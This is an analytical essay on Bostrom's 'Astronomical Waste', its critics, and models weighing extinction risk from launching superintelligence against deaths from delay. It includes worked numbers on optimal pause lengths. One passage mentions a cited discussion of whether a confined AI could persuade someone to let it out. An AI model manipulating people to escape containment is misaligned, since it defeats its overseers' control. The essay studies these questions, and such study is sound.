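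*Astronomical Waste* multiplies a rate of loss by the length of a delay, as the argument from the daily death toll does. Both arguments assume that technology will one day stop the loss, and both appear to favour moving as fast as possible if one ignores the chance that hurrying could prevent the technology from ever arriving.

The death toll from delay counts existing people, and anyone can check it against the United Nations' estimates. Bostrom counted people who would have existed if humanity had settled space sooner, and their number depends on guesses about future technology. Deaths from ageing would fall once a cure reached people, even if nobody ever left the Earth, but Bostrom's loss would continue until people were using the stars' energy.

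A century's delay takes away only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, but people now alive would lose almost everything. Bostrom's argument for patience therefore doesn't carry over to the deaths that delay causes unless one also accepts that future people count.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom mentions the risk that people will die of old age, but he gives no daily toll or other number of deaths. He doesn't name Yudkowsky or any other Singularitarian in the body of the paper. When he mentions the Singularity, he calls it "so-called" and puts the word in quotation marks. PhilArchive's record of the paper lists three of its references, two by Bostrom and one by Ćirković, though such lists are often incomplete.

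Bostrom had already given the figure of 150,000 deaths a day in a footnote to *Existential Risks*, a year before *Astronomical Waste* appeared. The footnote is an exception to his claim that existential risks cause no suffering to anyone now alive. If a good future is one that includes many of the people living today, their deaths are part of an existential disaster already under way. This comes close to the moral premise of the argument for speed, but Bostrom gave no source for the number and didn't use it to call for haste.

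Bostrom also knew the Singularitarians' work. In the same paper, he referred readers to an early version of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* when discussing how a badly programmed superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In the acknowledgements he thanked Brian Atkins, who was then funding the Singularity Institute, and Robin Hanson, who had collected the comments on Vinge's idea. He cited Yudkowsky again in the paper on ethical issues, once on giving an AI friendly goals and once on whether a confined AI could persuade someone to let it out.

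These references show that Bostrom read Yudkowsky on the dangers of superintelligence, but not that the death toll argument inspired *Astronomical Waste* or that Bostrom wrote it as a reply. His only known source for the cost of delay is Ćirković, who in turn thanked him for discussions of the manuscript. The arguments on the Extropians list may have influenced him too, but nothing in these papers establishes that.

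### How the phrase changed its meaning

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean what humanity loses before it settles space, so the waste is already happening, and some of it is unavoidable even if everything goes well. LessWrong's *Astronomical waste* still defines the phrase this way, explaining that each year humanity loses enough energy to have powered a civilisation like today's for many billions of years.

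Later writers have more often used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. Examples in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the phrase include Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2012 about the astronomical waste that would result if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal, who wrote in 2019 that extinction would itself be an astronomical waste. The entry suggests calling this loss "astronomical stakes", the title of a talk Bostrom gave in 2015, and keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

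If humanity died out, it would lose as much as it would from a delay lasting for the whole of the future, so the losses from extinction and from a shorter delay differ only in size. Readers also remembered the paper for its point about extinction. As early as June 2007, a post on the *Bayesian Investor Blog* summarized it as an argument that philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing the extinction of intelligent life, and left out the opening case for speed.

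A reader who knows only the later meaning may also misunderstand the argument. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Bostrom's paper the intellectual foundation for the view that preventing extinction matters far more than faster progress. According to the essay, Bostrom reasons that faster progress might at best save billions of lives, while extinction would also prevent an immense number of future ones. But Bostrom estimated that a single second's delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. He compared future lives lost to delay with future lives lost to extinction, so the size of the future population did not affect the result. The essay's version compares existing people with future people, so the result depends on how many future people there would be and how much they count. Someone who gives future people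 no weight would reject that version, and Bostrom had said in 2003 that such a person might have good reason to want speed.

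## Does Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed hold up?

Bostrom's ranking holds for a total utilitarian who expects humanity to have a very long future and believes that people can make that future more likely. A critic might deny that possible future people count morally, that the future will be long, or that anyone can reduce existential risk. Another critic might accept all three premises but argue that speed makes humanity safer, because slow progress leaves it facing other dangers for longer.

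### How much possible people have to count

Someone who gives possible people no weight has no reason to accept the ranking, as Bostrom acknowledged in 2003. But many people think a future life matters, though less than the life of someone who already exists.

Giving future people's lives some weight, but less than present people's, changes the ranking less than one might expect. As Tarsney notes in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, humanity could survive on Earth for some 500 million years before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. If eight billion people were alive throughout that time, they would live four billion billion years in total. If superintelligence gave each of the 8.2 billion people alive today another 1,400 years, as Bostrom's mortality hazard implies, they would gain about 11.5 trillion years, about 350,000 times less. Even if a year of future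 life counted for a thousandth of a year of present life, future people would account for over 99 per cent of what extinction would destroy. If humanity settled space, a far smaller weight could give the same result.

Other people object to the multiplication itself, because they think each additional life adds less value than the one before, so that even a vast future has limited value. Suppose someone thinks the future, however many people it contains, is worth at most a hundred times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. At a launch risk of 10 per cent, they would find a year's wait worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.007 percentage points. That is far more than a total utilitarian would require, but a hundredth of the 0.69 points required by someone who counts only the living.

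So the ranking fails only for people who give possible lives a weight of zero or very close to it. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites a comparison by Derek Parfit that tests this view. Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of all people with one that kills everyone. If only the people alive at the time count, the second war is about 1 per cent worse than the first. Parfit thought it was far worse, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation. Anyone who agrees with him for that reason gives some weight to the people who would have come later.

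A person-affecting thinker can reply that people care about what happens after they die, so a war that kills everyone and destroys everything they worked for may harm them more than one that leaves survivors. That would make the war that kills everyone more than 1 per cent worse without counting anyone who doesn't exist. But it would not make that war millions of times worse, as Bostrom's ranking requires.

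Someone unsure which view is right might side with Bostrom because so much more is at stake if he is correct. Even a one in a thousand chance that possible people count would make the expected loss enormous. But this reasoning favours whichever moral theory puts the most at stake, however implausible, so a person who thinks possible people probably don't count has good reason to distrust it.

### A future that stays dangerous

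Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on humanity lasting about a billion years if it gets through its present dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, the longer paper behind his post, Thorstad observes that many philosophers believe both that humanity faces a high risk of destroying itself and that reducing this risk is astronomically valuable. He argues that the first belief undermines the second, although it seems to support it. If the risk remains high, humanity probably won't last long enough for that value to exist.

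For example, suppose humanity faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, for ever. It has a 0.99 chance of surviving one year, a 0.99<sup>2</sup> chance of surviving two, and so on. The expected number of years it survives is the sum of these chances:

0.99 + 0.99<sup>2</sup> + 0.99<sup>3</sup> + … = 99.

Humanity could therefore expect to last about a century. Removing all the risk for the coming year would take one factor of 0.99 out of each term and raise the sum to 100. This would add just one year to the expected future, because the danger would resume afterward.

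Each percentage point of safety today is worth less when the future is more dangerous. If the annual risk were 10 per cent, a perfectly safe year would lengthen the expected future from nine years to ten. The gain is again one year, but it requires removing ten percentage points of risk, so each point is worth only about five weeks.

If risk continues, one percentage point of safety is worth a far shorter delay than Bostrom's ten million years. Suppose a precaution raises the chance of a successful launch from 99 to 100 per cent, but the 1 per cent annual risk continues whether or not the launch succeeds. After a year's delay, the chance of having survived and launched successfully is 0.99 × 1.00, the same as the 0.99 without the precaution, so the extra percentage point of safety is worth a delay of one year.

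| Extinction risk per year | Expected length of the future | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom could reply that he meant a reduction of one percentage point in the total risk over the whole future. His figure would then be correct, but nobody could achieve that reduction by acting only now. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity has about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting even a thousand years. Raising its chance of lasting a billion years by a percentage point would require making almost all of those years safer. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad also argues more broadly that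 the leading models leave out morally relevant quantities and so inflate the value of reducing risk.

A better reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a permanently low level. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives one reason to expect this. A civilisation with independent settlements around many stars could survive the loss of any one of them. Thorstad regards the time of perils as the most plausible defence for someone who thinks present risk is high, but he doubts that the risk will fall far enough.

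Settling space would protect humanity from an asteroid or an epidemic, but perhaps not from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people to other stars. Ord warns that war or destructive ideas could spread between settlements that stayed in contact.

Thorstad's assumption of constant risk is hard to believe too. In a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a reader pointed out that even a one in 10,000 risk each century would leave humanity with practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The reader found such certainty absurd, and noted that people routinely make failures less likely. A long future can also dominate the calculation even if it is improbable. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will soon fall to one in a billion a year, humanity's expected future is at least ten million years. A defender of Bostrom therefore only has to show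 that the time of perils might end.

### Whether anyone can lower the risk

Delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. It would achieve nothing if Yudkowsky had been right in 1998 that a superintelligence's makers could hardly influence how it behaved, and little if the important discoveries required working with the finished machine.

A total utilitarian who expects a billion-year future can justify delaying launch for more research even if that research probably won't reduce the risk. Suppose a year's research has a one in a hundred chance of cutting the launch risk by one percentage point, and otherwise has no effect. The expected reduction is 0.01 percentage points, about 100,000 times what this person needs to justify the wait.

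A small chance that a pause would make the launch safer does not justify waiting, however, if the pause is equally likely to make it more dangerous. Suppose a pause is as likely to raise the launch risk from 10 to 11 per cent, by leaving the work to less careful developers, as it is to lower it to 9 per cent. The expected risk is still 10 per cent. If the odds are instead 51 to 49 in favour of lowering it, the expected risk falls by 0.02 percentage points, and a total utilitarian should again want to wait.

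Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell odds of 51 to 49 from even odds. People who follow Bostrom's ranking strictly would still have to act on their best guess, even though a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths. One can reasonably be uneasy about this and still care about future people. One might require better evidence before accepting a large and predictable loss, but that would mean no longer simply maximising expected value.

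In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord gives a different reason to work on reducing risk. He points out that most improvements would have happened eventually, so a scientist who makes a discovery has usually just brought it forward by a few years. But no one can reverse extinction, so preventing it may change the whole future. The benefit lasts only until the next catastrophe, so Thorstad's argument applies here too.

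Prioritising safety also doesn't have to cause delay. If a laboratory hires more people to study a machine's goals while its other engineers continue their work, it may reduce the risk without moving the launch date. Bostrom's ranking favours this hiring over an equally expensive attempt to bring the launch forward. It favours a pause only if the pause would reduce the risk.

### When haste might be safer

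If the time of perils is real, the value of waiting depends on what will end it. Suppose other dangers carry a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and only superintelligence can remove them. Each year of waiting then lowers the chance of reaching the long future by 1 per cent. At a launch risk of 10 per cent, a year's wait would have to cut that risk by 0.91 percentage points to be worthwhile, even for a total utilitarian who expects a billion safe years afterwards. This is more than the 0.69 points needed to make up for ordinary deaths.

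If the danger will instead pass whatever happens with superintelligence, perhaps because governments will agree to control the weapons involved, waiting would not add to it. A total utilitarian could then go back to accepting a long delay for a tiny reduction in launch risk.

When Bostrom recommended building superintelligence before nanotechnology, he assumed that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually. Humanity would then have to face the risk from superintelligence either way, so the choice was which technology to develop first.

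Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction if people face it without superintelligence, and that launching superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Hurrying is therefore safer as long as the launch risk stays below 28 per cent. Bostrom did not estimate how much care people would have to give up to finish first.

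The argument works only if a particular danger is both serious and likely to arrive before superintelligence. The Singularitarians of the 1990s thought nanotechnology was such a danger, but the war they feared did not happen. Engineered disease may be a better example now. Natural dangers are far too small to justify much haste. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction at less than one in a thousand per century, because humanity has already survived for thousands of centuries. At that rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut a 10 per cent risk from launching superintelligence by more than 0.0009 percentage points.

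The 2009 essay *Why safety is not safe*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, made the more general point that holding technology back is dangerous too. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner supported a similar idea in *Existential risk and growth* (2020) with a mathematical model in which society can direct research towards producing more or making life safer. Under moderate assumptions, the risk of extinction rises as the economy grows and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. This happens because people learn to make dangerous things before they are rich enough to want to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run.

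Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gave a simpler reason for the same result, one that holds even if society spends nothing on safety. Faster progress shortens the time that humanity spends at each level of technology. If humanity must spend 50 years at a level with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction and another 50 at a level with a 0.5 per cent annual risk before it becomes safe, its total risk is about 26 per cent. Doubling the pace cuts the total to about 14 per cent. But all of that risk comes in the first 50 years, when the slower path has a risk of only 5 per cent, so someone who looked only at the next few decades would conclude that faster progress was more dangerous.

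This example contains only what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Goff (2025) explains that state risk lasts as long as humanity stays at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from inventing something new and then passes. A stockpile of nuclear weapons is a state risk, because every year brings another chance of war. An experiment that might destroy the world the first time anyone tries it is a transition risk, and carrying it out sooner does not make it safer.

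Working faster can increase transition risk. Suppose researchers could complete a series of dangerous experiments in ten years at a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent in total. If they finished in five years and the annual risk doubled, the total would stay about the same. But if working twice as fast made them careless and quadrupled the annual risk, the total would be nearly 10 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this possibility in a passage that 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) quotes. They find that the safest rate of growth may then be limited, but that it remains above zero as long as any state risk exists.

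Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more emphatic in the abstract of a later version, included in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), where they write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth can make people both richer and safer. This is good evidence against the assumption that stopping all progress would be safe, but weaker evidence for hurrying to build superintelligence. Launch risk is mostly a transition risk, and launching before researchers understand the machine's goals is probably more dangerous than launching later.

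The 2024 result also concerns an equal acceleration of every field, including safety research. A company racing to build superintelligence speeds up one technology and may draw talented people away from making it safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that acceleration can increase risk if governments fail badly enough. Someone who thinks competition is already forcing developers to neglect safety could accept the model and still oppose the race.

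The distinction between state and transition risk also helps in judging a pause. A pause would keep humanity at its present level of technology, so the state risks of that level would continue, including any danger from existing AI. But the pause might reduce the transition risk of launching superintelligence. Whether it made people safer overall would depend on the size of each effect, which the growth models don't estimate for superintelligence.

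### Progress that brings the end forward

Faster progress would be worth less than it seems if it also brought forward the end of humanity. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord imagines moving all of civilisation forward by a year, so that every later invention and improvement arrives a year early. Life gets better over time, so people in almost every future year would be better off. But the value of the change depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year early.

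The end might come on a fixed date, for example when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Advancing progress would then remove a year at today's quality of life and add one at the quality of life humanity has reached by the end. Let *v*<sub>0</sub> be the value of a year now, *v*<sub>1</sub> the value of a year at the end, and *a* the number of years by which progress moves forward. The gain is approximately

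(*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>)*a*.

Or the end might come from something that progress produces, such as an easily made weapon that destroys civilisation soon after its discovery. Bringing everything forward by a year then brings the weapon forward too. Humanity has all the same experiences as before, except that it loses a year at today's level. The change in value is

−*v*<sub>0</sub>*a*,

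which is a loss whenever life today is good overall. Ord compares it to skipping an early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

If a year at the end is worth ten times as much as a year now, a one-year advance gains the value of nine present years when the end is fixed and loses the value of one when the end moves. Advancing progress is therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of a fixed end is more than 10 per cent. Ord argues that defenders of progress have left out a question on which their case depends, but he does not claim that progress is bad.

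He thinks the loss Bostrom attributes to delay mostly avoids this problem. If humanity settled space earlier, it would reach its full population earlier, but the stars would still burn out at the same time. The loss from delay is therefore real if humanity survives until then. If superintelligence or some later invention would destroy humanity first, hurrying could also bring that destruction forward.

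Ord's problem is less serious for someone who cares only about people now alive. If humanity's end were thousands of years away, people alive today would benefit from an earlier cure for ageing, and few of them would live long enough to lose the final year. But if launching superintelligence itself ended humanity, they would lose their remaining years.

Even if humanity will end at a fixed date, advancing progress adds little compared with reducing risk. If humanity would last a million years at a high and steady level, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks improving the chance of survival by that much is far easier. He estimates that moving all of civilisation forward by a year might take a year's effort from everyone alive.

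Another criticism of Bostrom's ranking is that it focuses too narrowly on existential risk. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning supports anything that greatly improves humanity's long-term potential. In Ord's framework, making every future year 1 per cent better is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80 to 80.8 per cent. Forethought similarly argues that several other kinds of work may be as valuable as reducing existential risk. If so, developers have another reason to take their time, since a superintelligence could lock in a mediocre future even if it killed no one.

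A civilisation that takes its time does lose some of the universe. Space is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, at a rate of about three a year. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord estimates what delay costs a civilisation that wants to settle as much of the universe as it can:

| Delay before setting out | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about one part in 5 billion |
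| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 50 million years | about 1% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

By this measure, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, several times Bostrom's figure. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, considers whether the loss of whole galaxies calls for "a grand strategy of haste" and concludes that it doesn't, because the proportion lost each year is so small. His estimates assume that the expansion of the universe will continue to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts. That assumption could be wrong, but a delay of a few decades would sacrifice very little even if the true rate of loss were a thousand times higher.

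### Which objections support speed

If possible future people count for nothing, there is again a case for speed, because most people now alive will die within decades unless a cure for ageing arrives. It may be reasonable for them to accept some risk in launching superintelligence in exchange for a chance of much longer lives. How much risk they should accept depends on how quickly safety research would reduce it.

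A large background risk supports speed even for a total utilitarian, provided that superintelligence would remove it. If other dangers carry a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction and the launch risk is about 10 per cent, launching a year earlier justifies up to 0.9 percentage points of additional launch risk. If the only other dangers are natural, launching a year earlier justifies less than a thousandth of a point. People who want to hurry for this reason need to name the danger and explain how a superintelligence would remove it.

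Thorstad's argument mainly weakens the case for safety. If humanity has only about a century left, both a safe launch and an early one are worth far less than Bostrom supposed. Thorstad's argument also makes the daily death toll harder to dismiss, because people alive today would be a large share of everyone who will live from now on. But a risk that nobody can reduce, and that superintelligence would not remove, is not a reason to launch sooner.

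Doubt that research can lower the risk of launching superintelligence supports speed only if one is confident that waiting would achieve almost nothing or make matters worse. A total utilitarian who is unsure should still prefer to wait, unless waiting adds more risk than they expect research to remove.

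## How long is it worth waiting if only people alive today count?

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom weighs the danger of extinction against that of dying of old age, a comparison he had left open in *Astronomical Waste*. He counts only people who already exist, and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it they have only months to live. If they wait, a more skilful surgeon may become available, or they may have a fatal heart attack first.

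In all of Bostrom's models, the launch is a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds. He admits that superintelligence may instead arrive through many small steps, but he expects the same considerations to apply.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence at once or never building it. Without it, people now alive would live another 40 years on average. Bostrom gets this number by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. After a successful launch, everyone would have the mortality hazard of a healthy young adult and live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the launch risk, launching raises life expectancy when

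(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for differences in the quality of life. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the mortality hazards before and after the launch, and let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the value of a year of life before and after it. Launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

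When the hazard is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard, so *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400. Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. The break-even risks are:

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
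| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing. Someone who expects superintelligence to improve medicine without curing ageing, and to leave life otherwise unchanged, would break even at a risk of one in three.

The figure also depends on people having no other way to live for centuries. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that research without superintelligence will give people alive today the same 1,400 years. Their life expectancy if nobody ever launches is then 176 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk falls to 87 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, the break-even risk falls to 49 per cent. Bostrom discusses such a breakthrough later in the paper but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

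### Waiting for the risk to fall

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful models are about when to launch it. In the first of these, safety research removes a constant share of the remaining launch risk each year, while people go on dying at the rate *m*<sub>0</sub>. If the risk today is *p*<sub>0</sub> and research removes a share *g* of it each year, the risk after *t* years is *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

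*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they do best to launch at once. Otherwise, they should wait until the launch risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, that threshold is about 18.6 per cent. While the risk is above the threshold, another month of research saves more expected years than are lost to deaths during that month.

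Bostrom gives the best waits for a wide range of assumptions, including these:

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

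People have little reason to wait if research achieves almost nothing, and they don't need to wait long if it works very quickly. The longest waits come between these extremes, when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. (For a risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the paper repeats the 14.3 years given for a risk of 80 per cent. That appears to be a slip, since the formula gives about 31 years.)

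If research is reducing the risk, repeating the calculation a year later and counting only the people then alive doesn't prolong the wait. One reader had wondered whether people who kept repeating it would wait for ever. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After a year the risk is 45 per cent, and the best remaining wait is 8.4 years.

In 2021 Binder published a similar model about the survival of humanity instead of individuals. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the chance of a successful launch is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard, which here is the annual risk that something else destroys humanity. If a year's research cuts the launch risk from 10 to 9 per cent, the chance of success rises from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 per cent. Humanity should wait if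 the background hazard is lower than that.

If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year and research removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, Binder's rule is to launch once the launch risk falls to about 1 per cent. Bostrom's threshold for the same research is 18.6 per cent. The two formulas have nearly the same form, but Bostrom's includes deaths from ordinary causes, which far outnumber the expected deaths from a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction.

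Binder also pointed out that a government might care mainly about its own survival. If it thought it had a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would want to launch superintelligence once the risk of doing so fell to about 9 per cent. Publishing a new safety technique could then make humanity less safe, if the technique lowered the risk enough for that government to want to launch but not enough to justify the launch for everyone else.

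### How many people die during the wait

The waits Bostrom calculates are too short because his model overstates how many people will die in the near future. It assumes a constant hazard of 1/40, so about 2.5 per cent of people die each year, compared with about 0.76 per cent in reality. In the model, about 200 million people die during a year's delay, but the actual number would be about 62 million.

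A constant hazard gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths in the early years. Few people die in their thirties and many die in their eighties, so in a population with a median age of about 30, most deaths are decades away. Bostrom adopts the constant hazard in an appendix and doesn't defend it in any of the appendices. Some of his later models let the hazard change when superintelligence becomes possible, but they also start from 1/40 per year.

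The error makes no difference to the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the average number of years people have left. It matters a great deal for a short delay. In the model, everyone who survives until a successful launch gains the same 1,400 years, whatever their age, so the loss from waiting depends on how many people die during the wait.

One can correct for this by putting the actual death rate into the threshold in place of *m*<sub>0</sub>. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the threshold for launching falls from 18.6 to 6.1 per cent. The waits change as follows:

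| Launch risk now | Share of risk removed each year | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | none | 4.7 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20.0 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat exaggerated, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged. But even a wait several years shorter than 11.3 years would be far longer than eight months.

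In the earlier break-even example, a year's wait was worthwhile if research could cut a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent. On Bostrom's model, people facing that choice should launch immediately. The results differ almost entirely because he uses a higher death rate.

Even with the correction, launching at once is sometimes better than waiting. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile at the actual death rate only when the risk is above about 39 per cent, so people facing a 20 per cent risk should still launch at once.

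### How much extra years are worth

Most of the benefit in these models comes from years that people would live centuries from now. Bostrom next considers people who value distant years less than near ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk in the choice between now and never then falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

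Discounting also lengthens the best wait, as long as life after the launch is no better than life now. For a 20 per cent risk and progress of 10 per cent a year, Bostrom finds the wait rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. For a 50 per cent risk and progress of 1 per cent a year, it rises from zero to 29.1 years. If progress is only 0.1 per cent a year, the wait is 142.3 years. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, so in practice this means never launching.

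If superintelligence would also make life better, people have a reason to launch sooner. With a 50 per cent risk, progress of 10 per cent a year and a 3 per cent discount rate, the best wait is 11.3 years if life after the launch is as good as it is now, and 6.7 years if it is twice as good. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about three and a half years, because someone killed by the launch loses that life just as someone who dies before it does.

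If life improves enough after the launch, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait, because impatient people don't want to put off the improvement. In the example where life becomes twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5 to 3 per cent cuts the best wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years. If life were no better after the launch, the same change would lengthen the wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years.

People may also think that each additional year matters less the longer they have already lived. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of a life of *x* years is

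*u*(*x*) = *x*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ).

A larger γ means a more cautious person. Bostrom uses 0.26, from studies of how people value length of life in health decisions. At that value, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. Researchers could hardly test how people value their thousandth year, so using the same γ for such long lives is a guess.

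Adding this adjustment to the 3 per cent discount rate and the doubled quality of life lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait rises from nothing to 1.1 years. Bostrom also reports that, by the best launch time, a risk that started at 50 per cent has fallen to 20.6 per cent, and one that started at 95 per cent has fallen to 21.6 per cent. So even on the more cautious assumptions, and with fairly good safety research, people now alive would accept about a one in five chance of dying in the launch.

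The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in 2024. As Bostrom describes it, a planner who wants to maximise total well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person spends in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per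 cent.

Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI lowers mortality as well. A rich person gains little from more income but may value another year of life as much as ever. This is one reason such high risks can be acceptable in Bostrom's models, where the main benefit is longer life.

### Reaching the capability quickly and then pausing

The models so far assume that someone could launch superintelligence today. Nobody can, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and the launch.

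Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can examine it, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again after they have solved the easier problems. These are the rates he assumes, with the share of risk that would be left at the end of each stage:

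| Stage of the pause | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk left, compared with the start of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 40% (31%) |
| Fourth | unlimited | 2% | falls slowly |

The best pauses are short because the first 16 months of a pause remove almost half the risk and the next five years remove much less. The next table gives some of Bostrom's results for scenarios in which research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year during Phase 1. The percentages at the top are the risk of launching at the start of Phase 1, so if superintelligence arrives later, there is less risk left for the pause to remove.

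| When a launch becomes possible | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | no pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of the pauses in this table end exactly when one of the stages does, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. In most cases, then, the best pause lasts until research slows down, and Bostrom assumed the timing. If research kept removing 25 per cent of the risk each year, someone with an initial risk of 50 per cent would do best to pause for about four years instead of 1.3 (ignoring the diminishing value of extra years). Nobody has had such a system to study, so there is no evidence about how long the fast progress would last.

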